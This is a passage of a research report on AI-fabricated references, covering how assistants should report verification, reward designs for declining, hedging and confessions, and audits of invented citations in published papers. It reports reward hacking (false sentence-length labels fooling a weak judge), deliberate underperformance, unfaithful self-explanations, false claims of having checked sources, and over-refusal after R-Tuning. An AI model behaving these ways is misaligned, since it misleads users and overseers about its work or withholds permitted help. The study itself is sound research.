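If the leaflet writer uploaded the 2000 trial, such a feature could point to the sentence with the results for day seven, and the writer could compare it with the leaflet in a few seconds. This is more useful than a reference to a whole article. But a genuine passage may still not support the statement next to it, and the feature can't point to a better paper that nobody uploaded.

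Measurements suggest that support is often the weaker point. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* cites ALCE, a 2023 benchmark on which even the best systems fully supported only about half of their answers with the sources they cited. Those systems are now old, so the figure is not a reliable estimate of the current rate.

Legal research tools can search a database of court judgments, which is partly why lawyers pay for them. Naboulsi cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that reported failure rates of 17 to 33 per cent in commercial versions of these tools. Naboulsi treats these failures as fabricated citations, and notes that a tool with access to the judgments may still retrieve the wrong one. A real judgment that decides a different point is as useless in court as an invented one, and the mistake takes longer to find.

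The difference matters for assistants that search, read and write a long report by themselves. A program can check in seconds that all fifty links in such a report work, but checking that each page says what the report claims takes far longer.

A reasonable first check is for the assistant to compare the abstract with the user's exact claim. That should be enough to rule out the 2004 paper for the leaflet. An assistant that has read only the abstract should say so, since a limitation may appear only in the full text.

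### Saying "I checked" without checking

A user who reads "I've confirmed this on PubMed" will probably not check the reference again. A false claim to have checked can do more harm than a false reference alone, because the user then skips the check that would have caught the error.

Anthropic has evidence that a model's account of its own work can be unreliable even when the answer is right. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude describes the method taught in school, carrying the one. The researchers found that it used two parallel processes, one to estimate the total and another to work out the last digit. They suggest that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing it. When they gave Claude a hint about the answer to a difficult problem, it sometimes worked backward to find steps that would lead to that answer.

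These examples concern arithmetic, so they don't show how often models falsely claim to have looked up a source, but a similar explanation for such claims is plausible. People who write "I checked the database" have usually done so, and a model trained on their writing can learn to put the phrase next to a reference even when it has no database to check.

When an assistant has a search tool, the software records whether the tool ran, so nobody has to rely on the model's own account. In the test by Rao and Callison-Burch, GPT-5 skipped the search for about one paper in twenty, mostly famous ones, and still got 85 per cent of their details right from memory. If it had ended every answer with "I looked this up", that statement would have been false for those papers.

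The record of a search doesn't prove that the details came from the search results. The researchers point out that the companies' systems don't show whether a model copied a page number from a web page or reconstructed it from memory afterward. An assistant can therefore be right that it searched for a paper but wrong that the details came from the search.

What an assistant can accurately say depends on what happened:

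| What happened | An accurate statement |
|---|---|
| The model recalled a reference | "This is from memory and I haven't checked it." |
| It gave the same reference in several separate attempts | "I recall this consistently, but I haven't looked it up." |
| It found the paper but wrote out the details itself | "I found this paper. Please compare the details with its record." |
| Software copied the details from a database | "These details come directly from the PubMed record." |
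| It read the abstract and compared it with the claim | "The abstract supports this sentence. I haven't read the full paper." |

Developers could make the last two statements more trustworthy by having the software add them. An app could show a "copied from PubMed" label only after confirming that it had fetched the record, and never let the model write that label itself.

### When a search finds nothing

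If a search finds no match, a remembered paper is less likely to exist. How much less likely depends on how often the search misses real papers. In the vague-description test, every paper was real, but the model found nothing for 30.1 per cent of them with web search and for less than 2 per cent with a suitable database.

Suppose the assistant thinks a remembered paper has probability p of being real, and the search misses a share m of real papers. Assuming that it never appears to find an invented one, the probability that the paper exists after a failed search is

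pm / (pm + 1 − p)

With miss rates close to those two, this gives:

| Chance before the search | After a web search that misses 30% | After a database search that misses 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11% | 1% |
| 80% | 55% | 7% |

A model that was fairly confident the grapefruit trial exists should still rate the trial as more likely than not to exist after one unsuccessful web search. After an unsuccessful PubMed search, it should doubt its memory. These miss rates are illustrative, since a search for a full title should miss less often than one based on a vague description.

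Even purpose-built tools miss real papers. In Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment, 11.1 per cent of individual lookups found nothing. The share was 18.2 per cent for AI papers, partly because many of them are workshop papers or preprints. Naser had a model with web search re-examine 75 references that the databases had failed to confirm, and eight turned out to be real. Naboulsi used a language model with live web search to judge whether references existed, but its search results got worse during the study. It then failed to confirm real works, which made the fabrication rate look higher than it was.

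Establishing that no such paper exists takes much more work. Naboulsi needed questions that no published work could answer. For each candidate, software first searched four databases for similar titles and rejected the question if it found even a partial match. It then compared the question's meaning with that of the most similar search results and rejected the question if any were too close. This discarded some questions that were probably fine, but that was safer than keeping questions that published work could answer. Two web searches by an assistant are far less thorough.

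Suppose the assistant has only a general web search and it fails to turn up the 2000 trial. It could tell the leaflet writer:

"I searched the web for simvastatin and grapefruit juice with 'one week after' and with 'duration of effect', and found no trial that supports your sentence. I couldn't search PubMed, which covers this subject much better. The closest result was a 2004 trial, but it gave the drug only while people were still drinking the juice, so I wouldn't cite it for this. I think I remember a trial in *Clinical Pharmacology & Therapeutics* from around 2000 that tested the days after people stopped drinking it, but my search didn't confirm it, so it's only something to look for. If PubMed has nothing either, I'd change the sentence or ask a pharmacist."

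This reply reports the failed search before it offers the remembered paper, so the writer knows that one search has already failed to confirm it. It also names the search terms so that the writer can try different ones. If the assistant had searched PubMed thoroughly and still found nothing, it would have good reason to leave out the remembered trial. With a starting confidence of 30 per cent, the chance that the trial exists would fall to about 1 per cent, well below the earlier example's 10 per cent threshold for giving a lead to a user who always checks.

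## Experiments in training each kind of answer

A model may have some internal sign that a reference is false and still write it if training has taught it that answers with references score better. Developers often train models on comparisons, in which a person or an AI judge picks the better of two answers and the model learns to write more like the winner. So it matters whether references help an answer win, and whether irrelevant or invented ones help as much as good ones.

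### What raters and AI judges prefer

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a website where anyone could put a question to two unnamed models with web search and vote for the better answer. They collected 12,652 votes in seven weeks. Answers with more citations tended to win. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, so an increase of one unit on their normalized scale would raise the chance of winning from 50 to about 55 per cent, all else being equal. For about 800 conversations, they also had a language model check whether the cited pages supported the claims next to them. Irrelevant citations were almost as strongly associated with winning (a coefficient of 0.273) as supporting ones (0.285).

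These are correlations, and voters may have liked something else about the answers with many citations. The citations also came from web searches, so this is evidence about references that don't support the claims they are cited for, more than about fabricated ones.

Researchers seem less impressed by the number of citations. *SciArena* (2025), a similar site for questions about scientific literature, found a weaker preference for quantity and a clear preference for relevant, correctly placed citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalyzed 12,249 of its comparisons, judged by 102 researchers who could open the cited sources. After they adjusted for differences in length and content, an answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one standard deviation more variety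 in its sources made it 1.8 points more likely to win. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports the opposite for literature reviews, where the number of citations was almost decisive if one answer clearly had more, even when it discussed each work only briefly.

The most direct test of invented references, *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), used AI judges and 500 factual questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. A language model added made-up studies, names of institutions and scholarly jargon to the wrong answers and left the right ones plain. A judge choosing between the two answers at random would be correct half the time.

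| Judge | Correct choices | Correct after a warning about false authority |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% |

The last column is better evidence of the citations' effect than the middle one. The judges saw the same pairs of answers, and a warning alone corrected many of their choices, so the scholarly presentation must have caused a good part of the errors. The middle column doesn't isolate that effect, because the language model was also told to weaken the right answers, and some of the questions may have been hard.

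Having the judge review its own decision worked less well than the warning. Of the 106 pairs that Claude Opus 4.6 got wrong, the warning fixed 62 and the review only 28. In its review, the judge typically recognized that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still found no bias in its decision because the answer was relevant to the question.

Some judges do not favor answers with more references. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), adding genuine references to answers did not sway a GPT-4o-mini judge, even in a version with five to seven of them laid out in a formal academic style. Hou and colleagues gave the *SciArena* comparisons to four open models. All four preferred varied sources more strongly than the researchers did, but Skywork, the only one trained specifically to score answers, was 12.8 points less likely to choose an answer with one standard deviation more citations.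 A developer therefore has to test how references affect the particular judge it uses.

None of these studies trained a model on the preferences it measured. Naboulsi examined models that had already been through such training and found that they fabricate far more when the user asks for sources. About 34 per cent of their answers to a neutral prompt contained a fabricated reference, compared with 45 per cent when the prompt asked for a long answer without mentioning sources and 74 per cent when it asked for at least two academic citations. Three models that had only been pretrained fabricated less when asked for citations, partly because they rarely cited anything. A fourth pretrained model fabricated more, as the preference-trained models did.

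This pattern would appear if raters preferred answers with references, but it would also appear if the model had simply learned to follow instructions, since it would then supply two citations when told to. Naboulsi had also predicted that training would increase fabrication most on questions whose real source the model was unlikely to know, but fabrication increased about as much on questions with famous sources. The evidence that some feedback fails to discourage fabrication is therefore stronger than the evidence that feedback causes it.

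### A different reward for each reply

A developer who wants honest replies has to reward them, and each kind of reply needs a different reward. Experiments have trained models to decline and to state their confidence, but on questions of fact rather than requests for sources. The rewards for search directions and unverified leads are only proposals.

| Reply | What training would reward | Closest experiment |
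|---|---|---|
| Declining | Admitting ignorance over giving a wrong answer | Factual questions |
| Hedging | Stated confidence that matches how often the model is right | Factual questions and mathematics |
| Search strategy | A searcher who follows the directions finds a suitable source | A model that learns to search for itself |
| Unverified lead | Each detail separately, and an honest account of where it came from | Tests that mark each detail, without training |

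### Training a model to decline

The simplest way to teach a model to decline is by example. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues proposed R-Tuning, which trains a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it can't answer. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, built a version of R-Tuning to compare with their own method. They had a model answer each training question 256 times. If every answer was wrong, they replaced the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know".

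TruthRL uses reinforcement learning with three rewards: 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. With these rewards, answering has a higher expected score than declining only when the chance of being right is above 50 per cent. The model writes several responses to the same question, and training makes it more likely to write those that score above the group's average. If declining also scored −1, a group made up only of refusals and wrong answers would teach the model nothing, because every response would score the same. With a reward of 0, the refusals in that group score above average and become more common. When a group also contains right answers, training favours those most.

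Wei and colleagues trained on one set of questions and tested on that set and three others. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, without a search tool:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reward for right answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

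Rewarding only right answers made the model slightly more accurate, but it stopped declining altogether and gave more wrong answers. R-Tuning and TruthRL trained the model to decline about equally often. After TruthRL, 60 per cent of the answers it gave were right, up from 38 per cent. After R-Tuning, the share was 37 per cent, about what it would have been if the model had declined questions at random. R-Tuning did better on a second model, Qwen 2.5 7B, where the share rose from 27 to 46 per cent.

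R-Tuning also made the model decline questions it could have answered. Wei and colleagues tested the models on school mathematics problems, and the original model solved 83.0 per cent of them. After R-Tuning it solved 2.4 per cent and declined 91.3 per cent, while after TruthRL it solved 84.6 per cent and declined 2.7 per cent. A test that counts only false statements may not reveal this over-refusal, because the R-Tuned model also gave fewer wrong answers than the original.

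A more common drawback is a modest loss of right answers. TruthRL lowered Qwen's average accuracy from 22.7 to 18.6 per cent. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* gave its model a full point for either declining or answering correctly. It reports that the model declined 55.2 per cent of one set of factual questions and 27.5 per cent of a harder scientific set, and that the model lost less than 15 per cent of its previous accuracy.

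### Choosing how much a refusal should earn

Wei and colleagues also changed the reward for declining while keeping the penalty for a wrong answer at 1. They ran this comparison with documents from a search available to the model. The thresholds in the table follow from the arithmetic for a bonus of b:

| Reward for declining | Answer threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
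| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They consider the middle version best because they measure truthfulness as right answers minus wrong ones. The last version is better for the patient leaflet, where a false source might do three times as much harm as a right one does good. If each right answer earns 1 point and each wrong answer loses 3, the last version scores 3 points per hundred questions, compared with about −2 for the middle version and −23 for the first.

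Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 cost 6.1 right answers per hundred questions and prevented 3.6 wrong ones. So about 63 per cent of the answers that the model gave up would have been right, which is what the arithmetic predicts for answers that lie between thresholds of 50 and 75 per cent. (The researchers trained each version separately, so the match could be partly luck.)

This kind of training can also fail through what *KARL* (2026) calls an "abstention trap". Early in training, a model gets many questions wrong, so most of the groups of answers from which it learns about declining contain only refusals and wrong answers. Refusals score higher in these groups, and the model may settle on declining before it has learned which questions it can answer. Once every answer in a group is a refusal, they all score the same and the model learns nothing more from that question.

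### Would it carry over to references?

Training on reference requests seems likely to run into this trap. Topaz and colleagues found that only about one response in seven was correct in every field, so a small model asked for complete references could produce group after group of answers with none correct. A developer could reduce the risk by starting with famous papers or by giving points for each correct part of a reference.

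The best evidence for transfer is that TruthRL improved results on question sets not used in training. The most relevant is MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. The model seldom knows the answers, as is also the case with references. Before training, without search, Llama got 10.5 per cent right and 64.7 per cent wrong. Afterwards it got 8.2 per cent right and 16.0 per cent wrong, and declined the rest. Wrong answers therefore fell sharply, with only a small loss of right ones. But only about a third of the answers it still gave were right, although the reward favoured answering only when an answer was at least as likely to be right as wrong. If references behaved the same way, most invented ones would disappear, but any reference the model still gave would probably be false.

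Transfer may be weaker than this because asking for a reference differs from asking a factual question. A factual question usually asks for one thing, which the model either states or declines to state. A reference has many parts, all of which the model is expected to fill in, and several papers may be suitable. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" when asked for someone's birth date may not do the same when it doesn't know the third author of a clinical trial.

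*LegalCiteBench* (2026) tested how well 21 models cite court judgments without search. Telling them to decline when unsure made some of them less likely to fabricate, but they almost never produced the correct citation, with or without the instruction. They did much better at judging citations supplied by someone else, scoring from 40 to 96 on those tasks. This suggests that training could also reward a model for drafting a reference, examining it as if a stranger had written it, and withdrawing it if it looks false. Naboulsi tested a similar instruction on 12 open models. Telling them that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation cut the share of answers with any reference from 68 to 32 per cent.

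Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half of the biomedical requests, so a commercial model can learn to decline requests for references. This result doesn't show whether it learned to do so from training on references or on something else. A direct test would be to train a model only on short factual questions, ask it for both famous and obscure papers, and count the false references and needless refusals. On the present evidence, some transfer from factual questions to reference requests is likely, but a developer would be unwise to rely on it when reference requests are easy to add to the training data.

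### Rewarding honest confidence

To train a model to hedge, the score must depend on both whether its answer was right and how confident it claimed to be. One such score is the Brier score, (q − a)², where q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, so a model gets the best expected score by stating its true probability of being right.

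Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract this score from an ordinary point for a right answer:

reward = a − (q − a)²

Suppose the assistant writes out the full reference to the grapefruit trial and has a 30 per cent chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
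| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |

A model with a 30 per cent chance of being right earns the most reward on average by stating 30 per cent, and earns less by overstating its confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that the same holds for any probability, and that the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The second half of the proof matters because it does not hold for some proper scoring rules. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty for confident errors has no limit. A model with 50 per cent confidence in its best answer can expect 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 points. It would score higher by giving an answer that is certain to be false and stating a confidence of zero, which earns 0. A developer who chose this rule for references could therefore train a model to invent papers and state zero confidence in them.

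The Brier version avoids that fault but doesn't teach the model to decline. An honest answer earns p² on average, which is never below zero. A reference with a 5 per cent chance of being right earns slightly more than no reference, so the model is rewarded for writing it out in full and adding "I'm 5 per cent sure". The user then has a complete and probably false citation to paste into the leaflet. An app could solve this by hiding references below some level of confidence, or the developer could add a penalty for false ones.

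In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 20,000 questions that came with paragraphs of text. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed some or all of the paragraphs needed for the answer, which resembles getting incomplete search results. With an ordinary reward for right answers, the model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. With the Brier term, the gap was 3 points and accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1 per cent compared with 63.0 without it.

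On six other sets of questions, none of which covered references, the gap was 21 points, compared with 46 for the ordinary reward and 40 before any of this training. This is an improvement, but a figure that is off by 21 points would still badly mislead a user. In a second experiment, with mathematics problems, the researchers first had the model imitate written examples of reasoning about uncertainty. This version stated its confidence most accurately, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly.

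A proper scoring rule also penalises stock disclaimers. Suppose a model is 90 per cent likely to be right about half of its references and 10 per cent likely to be right about the others. If it attaches "I'm about 50 per cent sure" to all of them, its stated confidence is correct on average, but it loses 0.25 points under the Brier score every time. If it states 90 per cent for the first group and 10 per cent for the second, it loses an average of 0.09. By contrast, if a reward gives a point for any expression of doubt, a model would collect it by adding the same sentence to every answer.

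### Rewarding directions that work

A natural way to score search directions is to have someone follow them. An assistant without a search tool would write directions for finding a source for the leaflet's sentence. A person or an AI agent would then follow them within a fixed number of searches, and the assistant would earn a point if the tester found a paper supporting the sentence. Human testers would be slow and expensive, so most of the training would have to use agents.

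*ATTRICITE* comes closest, although its model does the searching itself. The model has five actions to find the paper that an author cited in a given passage. After training on 350 passages, a small model chose the correct paper for 59.8 per cent of 299 new passages, up from 49.4 per cent. Even a modest amount of training with a simple reward can improve a model's ability to find sources. This result does not show whether the model could explain to somebody else what to search for.

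The experiment also shows how vague advice could earn undeserved points. As a baseline, the researchers searched for the first eight significant words of each passage and took the top result, which was the right paper 35.5 per cent of the time. The figure would be lower for ordinary claims, because the researchers had kept only passages for which some query built from the text led to the paper. An assistant that wrote "try searching for the main words of your sentence" would do about as well as this baseline. A stronger agent might find the paper when told only to "look on PubMed", because it would work out the rest itself.

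The reward should therefore count only how much the assistant's directions improve on what the same agent finds without them. A deliberately weak agent would also help, because it would need the useful parts of the advice, such as adding "time factors" or looking for a trial that tested several days. The developer would also have to prevent the assistant from including an invented title in its directions. If an agent ignores the false title and finds a good paper anyway, the assistant still earns the reward, but a human reader might stop at the title and cite it.

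*ATTRICITE* measures separately whether the right paper appears in the search results and whether the model chooses it. Directions need to be tested the same way. If the 2000 trial appears in the results and the agent picks the 2004 paper, the directions gave good search terms but lacked a description of the study to look for.

### Scoring a lead one detail at a time

A reward for unverified leads has to let the model leave details out. As the earlier arithmetic showed, marking each detail separately does this if a missing detail earns zero and a wrong one loses points. Rao and Callison-Burch have shown that marking details separately works at scale, with 25,137 judgments on 2,793 references. They used the results to evaluate models and did not train on them.

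When they required every author's name instead of only the first, 310 entries were no longer marked correct for authors. In a third of these, the model had found the right paper but shortened the author list. Rewarding a model under this stricter rule would teach it to fill in names it doesn't know. When a citation is offered as a lead to check, "Lilja and others" must score higher than Lilja with two invented coauthors.

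The second part of the reward would cover disclosure. This should be easier to score than most kinds of honesty, because the scorer can check a statement like "From memory, and I haven't checked this" against the software's record of searches. The scorer should also deduct points when the model says this after looking the paper up. Otherwise, the model will learn to say it whether or not it is true.

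*Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (2025) defines a related task in which a model must attribute each part of its answer to either a supplied document or its own prior knowledge, so a reader can see which statements are backed by a document. The task does not cover the leaflet writer's problem, in which the model recalls the reference itself from memory.

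The format of a request can undo either part of the reward. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) warns that demanding an exact number of references can turn an honest refusal into a reply with the right structure and plenty of hedges but no substance. Training would need to include some requests like this and give a good score to a reply that offers two leads when the user demanded ten.

### Confessing after the answer

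OpenAI has tried a different approach, which trains the model to report on its answer without changing the answer itself. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a second output, written after the answer, that lists what a good answer should have done, states whether this one did it, and mentions any doubts. A judge rewards this confession only for honesty, and the model keeps the reward for its original answer even if it confesses to cheating.

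The idea depends on an honest confession being easier to produce than a correct solution. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a hard problem and a 50 per cent chance of fooling the judge with a fake solution. It will learn to fake. In the confession, a lie might also fool the judge half the time, but an honest admission is easy to write and verify. If the judge accepts honest admissions more than half the time, they will earn more reward on average than lies.

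In one experiment, the researchers asked a model for letters whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and scored them with a judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its length. Like a guessed PubMed number, the false labels made an answer look as if somebody had checked it. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting faulty letters. The same weak judge scored the confessions, but they became more accurate, and eventually nearly all were honest.

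Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after training on several kinds of misbehavior that the training had not covered. After training, a model that had misbehaved was more likely to name the instruction it had broken and less likely to say only that it was unsure. A test of models that deliberately do badly to avoid restrictions found the opposite result. In that test, the trained model often admitted giving wrong answers but did not admit why.

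An assistant trained this way might invent the Marchetti paper and then report that it had no basis for the authors or the page numbers. An app could use that report to withhold the reference or put a warning beside it. But the confession comes too late to prevent the invention, and the training doesn't make invention less rewarding. More fundamentally, the researchers found that models confess less reliably when a fault comes from genuine confusion than when it is intentional. If Anthropic is right that a familiar name can make a model behave as though it knew the answer, many invented references come from confusion, and the model would not detect a fault to confess.

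### Rewards that check a database

Several projects from 2025 and 2026 reward references that a program has checked. They train models that search, so the program checks a citation against the documents the model retrieved.

The reward for *DR Tulu* (2025), a model for writing research reports, has two such parts. The first is the share of the model's cited identifiers that belong to a document in its store. For the second, an AI judge gives each claim 1, 0.5 or 0 points according to how well the cited passages support it. The judge gives 0 to any uncited claim that it classifies as needing a citation. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) has a similar rule that gives 60 per cent of the weight to the quality of the support and 40 per cent to structure.

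An invented identifier earns nothing under these rules because it matches no document, but the rules also give a model little reward for admitting that it has no source. In *DR Tulu*, a report with no citations scores zero for valid identifiers, the same as a report whose identifiers are all invented. If the model can't find a source for the leaflet's sentence, it loses points for leaving the sentence uncited, which again rewards replacing it with a claim that is easier to cite.

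Other designs try to stop a model from adding citations for show. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains models to write and answer peer reviews, deducts a point if the citations in the text don't exactly match the reference list. It also penalizes reviews that average more than 3.5 citations per source. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) gives no credit for citations if the model answered without using a tool, and alters the evidence to see whether the answer depends on it. That should catch a model that answers from memory and adds a real source afterwards. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compares AI judges for checking citations. It cites earlier evidence that a model can improve under a weaker judge as long as the judge's scores point in the right direction.

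A model trained this way may still choose a safe but irrelevant paper. After training, *ATTRICITE* still did not select the author's choice for about 40 per cent of the passages. In some of those cases it may have found a good alternative or selected nothing. In the rest, it gave a real paper, with no errors in its record, that the author had not thought worth citing at that point.

For an assistant without a search tool, the equivalent would be to have the model write references from memory during training and have a program look up each one before giving the reward. This proposal would need a better checker than a simple database lookup. Naboulsi's program, which searched five databases, agreed with a human check on only 46 per cent of 50 references. Adding an AI judge that could search the web raised this to 96 per cent. But on a harder sample of 150, the combination was right about 72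 per cent of the time, after weighting for how the sample was drawn. Of 60 references that the judge called fabricated, 12 were not. The database search also accepted some references wrongly, as only 12 of 20 that it had confirmed were real.

A checker that rejects real references trains the model to withhold them. Suppose a checker rejects one real reference in five and catches every false one, and the model gets 1 point for an accepted reference and loses 3 for a rejected one. A reference that the model is certain of then earns an average of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. The confidence the model needs before answering rises from 75 to about 94 per cent, and it learns to withhold real papers that are missing from the databases, which are often the ones a user would have most trouble finding alone.

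## What happens to invented sources in real use

Some invented references will reach users no matter how well developers train their models. The harm they do depends on whether anyone looks them up before relying on them.

### How often people look

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 paid participants each asked a website ten questions of their own. The website replied with ChatGPT's answers, cut to three sentences. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Each citation was a small number that showed a web address when the participant moved the mouse over it. Some participants got addresses from a Google search on the answer, while others got random addresses left over from earlier participants' questions.

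Participants rated answers with citations as more trustworthy than answers without them, and one citation raised trust about as much as five. Random citations earned less trust than relevant ones, but the researchers report that they still raised trust compared with no citations. That advantage disappeared when participants checked the random citations. Those answers scored 7.55 out of 10 on average, against 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference small enough to be chance.

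Of the 1,976 answers with citations, participants checked 193, just under 10 per cent. About four in ten participants checked at least once, and those who did checked an average of 2.3 answers out of ten. Most people who check evidently do so only occasionally, so a developer can't simply divide users into those who check and those who don't.

If 90 per cent of leads go unchecked, a lead needs about a 73 per cent chance of being right to be worth giving, under the illustrative values used earlier. The unchecked share could be higher for the leaflet writer, because moving a mouse over a number is a very weak check and the experiment did not measure how many people read a source. But the writer has an editor to satisfy, while the participants had nothing at stake, so the share could also be lower.

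Participants who checked an answer also tended to trust it less. They may have checked because they already doubted it, or started to doubt it after finding an irrelevant address. If doubt led them to check, a warning such as "I haven't checked this" should make people check more often. None of the answers carried such a warning, so the experiment can't show how much it would help.

A US lawyer made nearly the same request as the leaflet writer. According to the Denver Gazette, she had already made her argument and asked ChatGPT for a case from the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to support it. ChatGPT supplied a plausible case name with invented reasoning. She assumed it was accurate, and her filing cited seven cases that don't exist.

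People who check their references can still miss an invented one. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, describe a dental paper that cited a computer scientist's unpublished manuscript as an article in *Nature*, with a DOI that didn't lead to it. A co-author said that ChatGPT had helped find possible references and that the team had reviewed and verified them all, but that this one had slipped in by accident during drafting.

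### Two audits with very different totals

In May 2026 Topaz, Roguin and Gupta published their audit of biomedical papers in *The Lancet*. It covers about 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central, a free archive, from January 2023 to February 2026. Of the 97.1 million references they could verify, 4,046 were fabricated, or about one in 24,000. CIDRAP reports that these appeared in 2,810 papers, 2,564 of which had only one or two. In a 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references that the researchers verified were fabricated.

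The trend is more worrying than the total. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference:

| Period | Papers affected |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references and arrived at a far larger number. They searched for each title in two large catalogues and then in Google Scholar. Some titles had no match even before ChatGPT existed, because of obscure works, typing errors and faults in the software that reads reference lists. That share stayed roughly level until late 2022 and then rose, and the researchers attribute the excess to language models. These are their estimates for August 2025:

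| Archive | Excess share of references | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science, law and humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Assuming that the trends continued to the end of the year, they estimate 146,932 invented references in 2025.

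At about 51 references per paper, the 0.27 per cent comes to roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers, while the *Lancet* audit found 51 per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025. The two audits cover about the same number of papers, so size doesn't explain the gap. The choice of archives doesn't explain much of it either. PubMed Central accounts for nearly two-thirds of the August estimate, and its 8,140 invented references in one month are twice what the *Lancet* audit found in more than three years.

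The main cause is probably how each study identified suspicious references. The *Lancet* team fetched the record for each PubMed number or DOI, compared it with the printed reference, and investigated mismatches. An invented reference with no identifier, or with one that led nowhere, was probably never compared. The team left out about 29 million of the 126 million references they collected, and invented references are likely to be overrepresented among those left out. Zhao, Wang and colleagues started from titles, so a missing identifier made no difference.

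The audits also differ in what they count. The *Lancet* team counted individual references, and only after several filters and failed searches in four databases. In tests, 91 per cent of the references their system flagged were fabricated, which suggests that a few hundred of the 4,046 are real. That percentage does not show how many fabricated references the system missed. Zhao, Wang and colleagues calculated a difference between two rates, scaled up for PubMed Central from a sample of one paper in ten, without determining whether any particular reference was invented. Their figure therefore includes anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022, such as authors citing more obscure works or software rewording the titles of real papers.

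The *Lancet* figure is best read as a minimum. The larger figure better reflects the scale of the problem if ordinary errors stayed as common as before 2023.

A third estimate falls between them. Naddaf and Quill worked with Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software, to analyse more than 4,000 publications from 2025. They checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of these, 65 had at least one reference that seemed to match no real publication, 22 had only genuine references and 13 were unclear. The 65 are about 1.6 per cent of the publications analysed, roughly seven times the share in the *Lancet* audit for 2025. If that rate held for the some 7 million scholarly publications of that year, more than 110,000 would contain such a reference.

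Both large audits found that the steep rise in invented references dates to the middle of 2024, and that these references are spread across many papers, with few in each. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. Zhao, Wang and colleagues think this is probably because authors accept a mixture of real and invented suggestions without checking each one.

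### What moderators and publishers catch

arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals review them, has moderators who can reject a submission. Zhao, Wang and colleagues explain that this moderation isn't designed to check reference lists. It still catches some invented references, because they tend to appear in papers with other faults. Among 30,981 rejected manuscripts, the rate reached 2.2 per cent of references by August 2025, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. But the researchers estimate that 78.8 per cent of nonexistent references get past the moderators.

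Peer review doesn't seem to catch many of the rest. The researchers checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3 per cent of those references were still there. But Grounded AI's chief executive told Naddaf and Quill that the company's software flags about ten times as many suspect references in submissions as in publications, which suggests that publishers stop most of them. The company has an interest in showing that screening works, but both findings could be right. The 85.3 per cent applies only to published papers, and many of the worst submissions may never have been accepted anywhere.

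Publishers told Naddaf and Quill what they do when they find an invented reference in a submission:

- Springer Nature withdraws the submission.
- Sage and Taylor & Francis may reject it, or may ask for a revision if the error doesn't affect the conclusions or suggest wider misconduct.
- Wiley may ask the author to clarify minor issues.

Individual editors can be stricter. A lead editor of the *Review of International Political Economy* rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 over fake references, and doesn't let authors resubmit them. After publication, the usual remedies are a correction or a retraction. Springer Nature's head of research integrity said a correction is possible when authors can show both where the error arose, for example in a translation tool, and that the rest of the paper is reliable.

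Mohammad Hosseini and David Resnik, who study research ethics, propose treating some invented citations as misconduct. In a literature review, the cited works are the data, so citing nonexistent ones amounts to making up data. In an ordinary paper, an invented reference may be mere carelessness.

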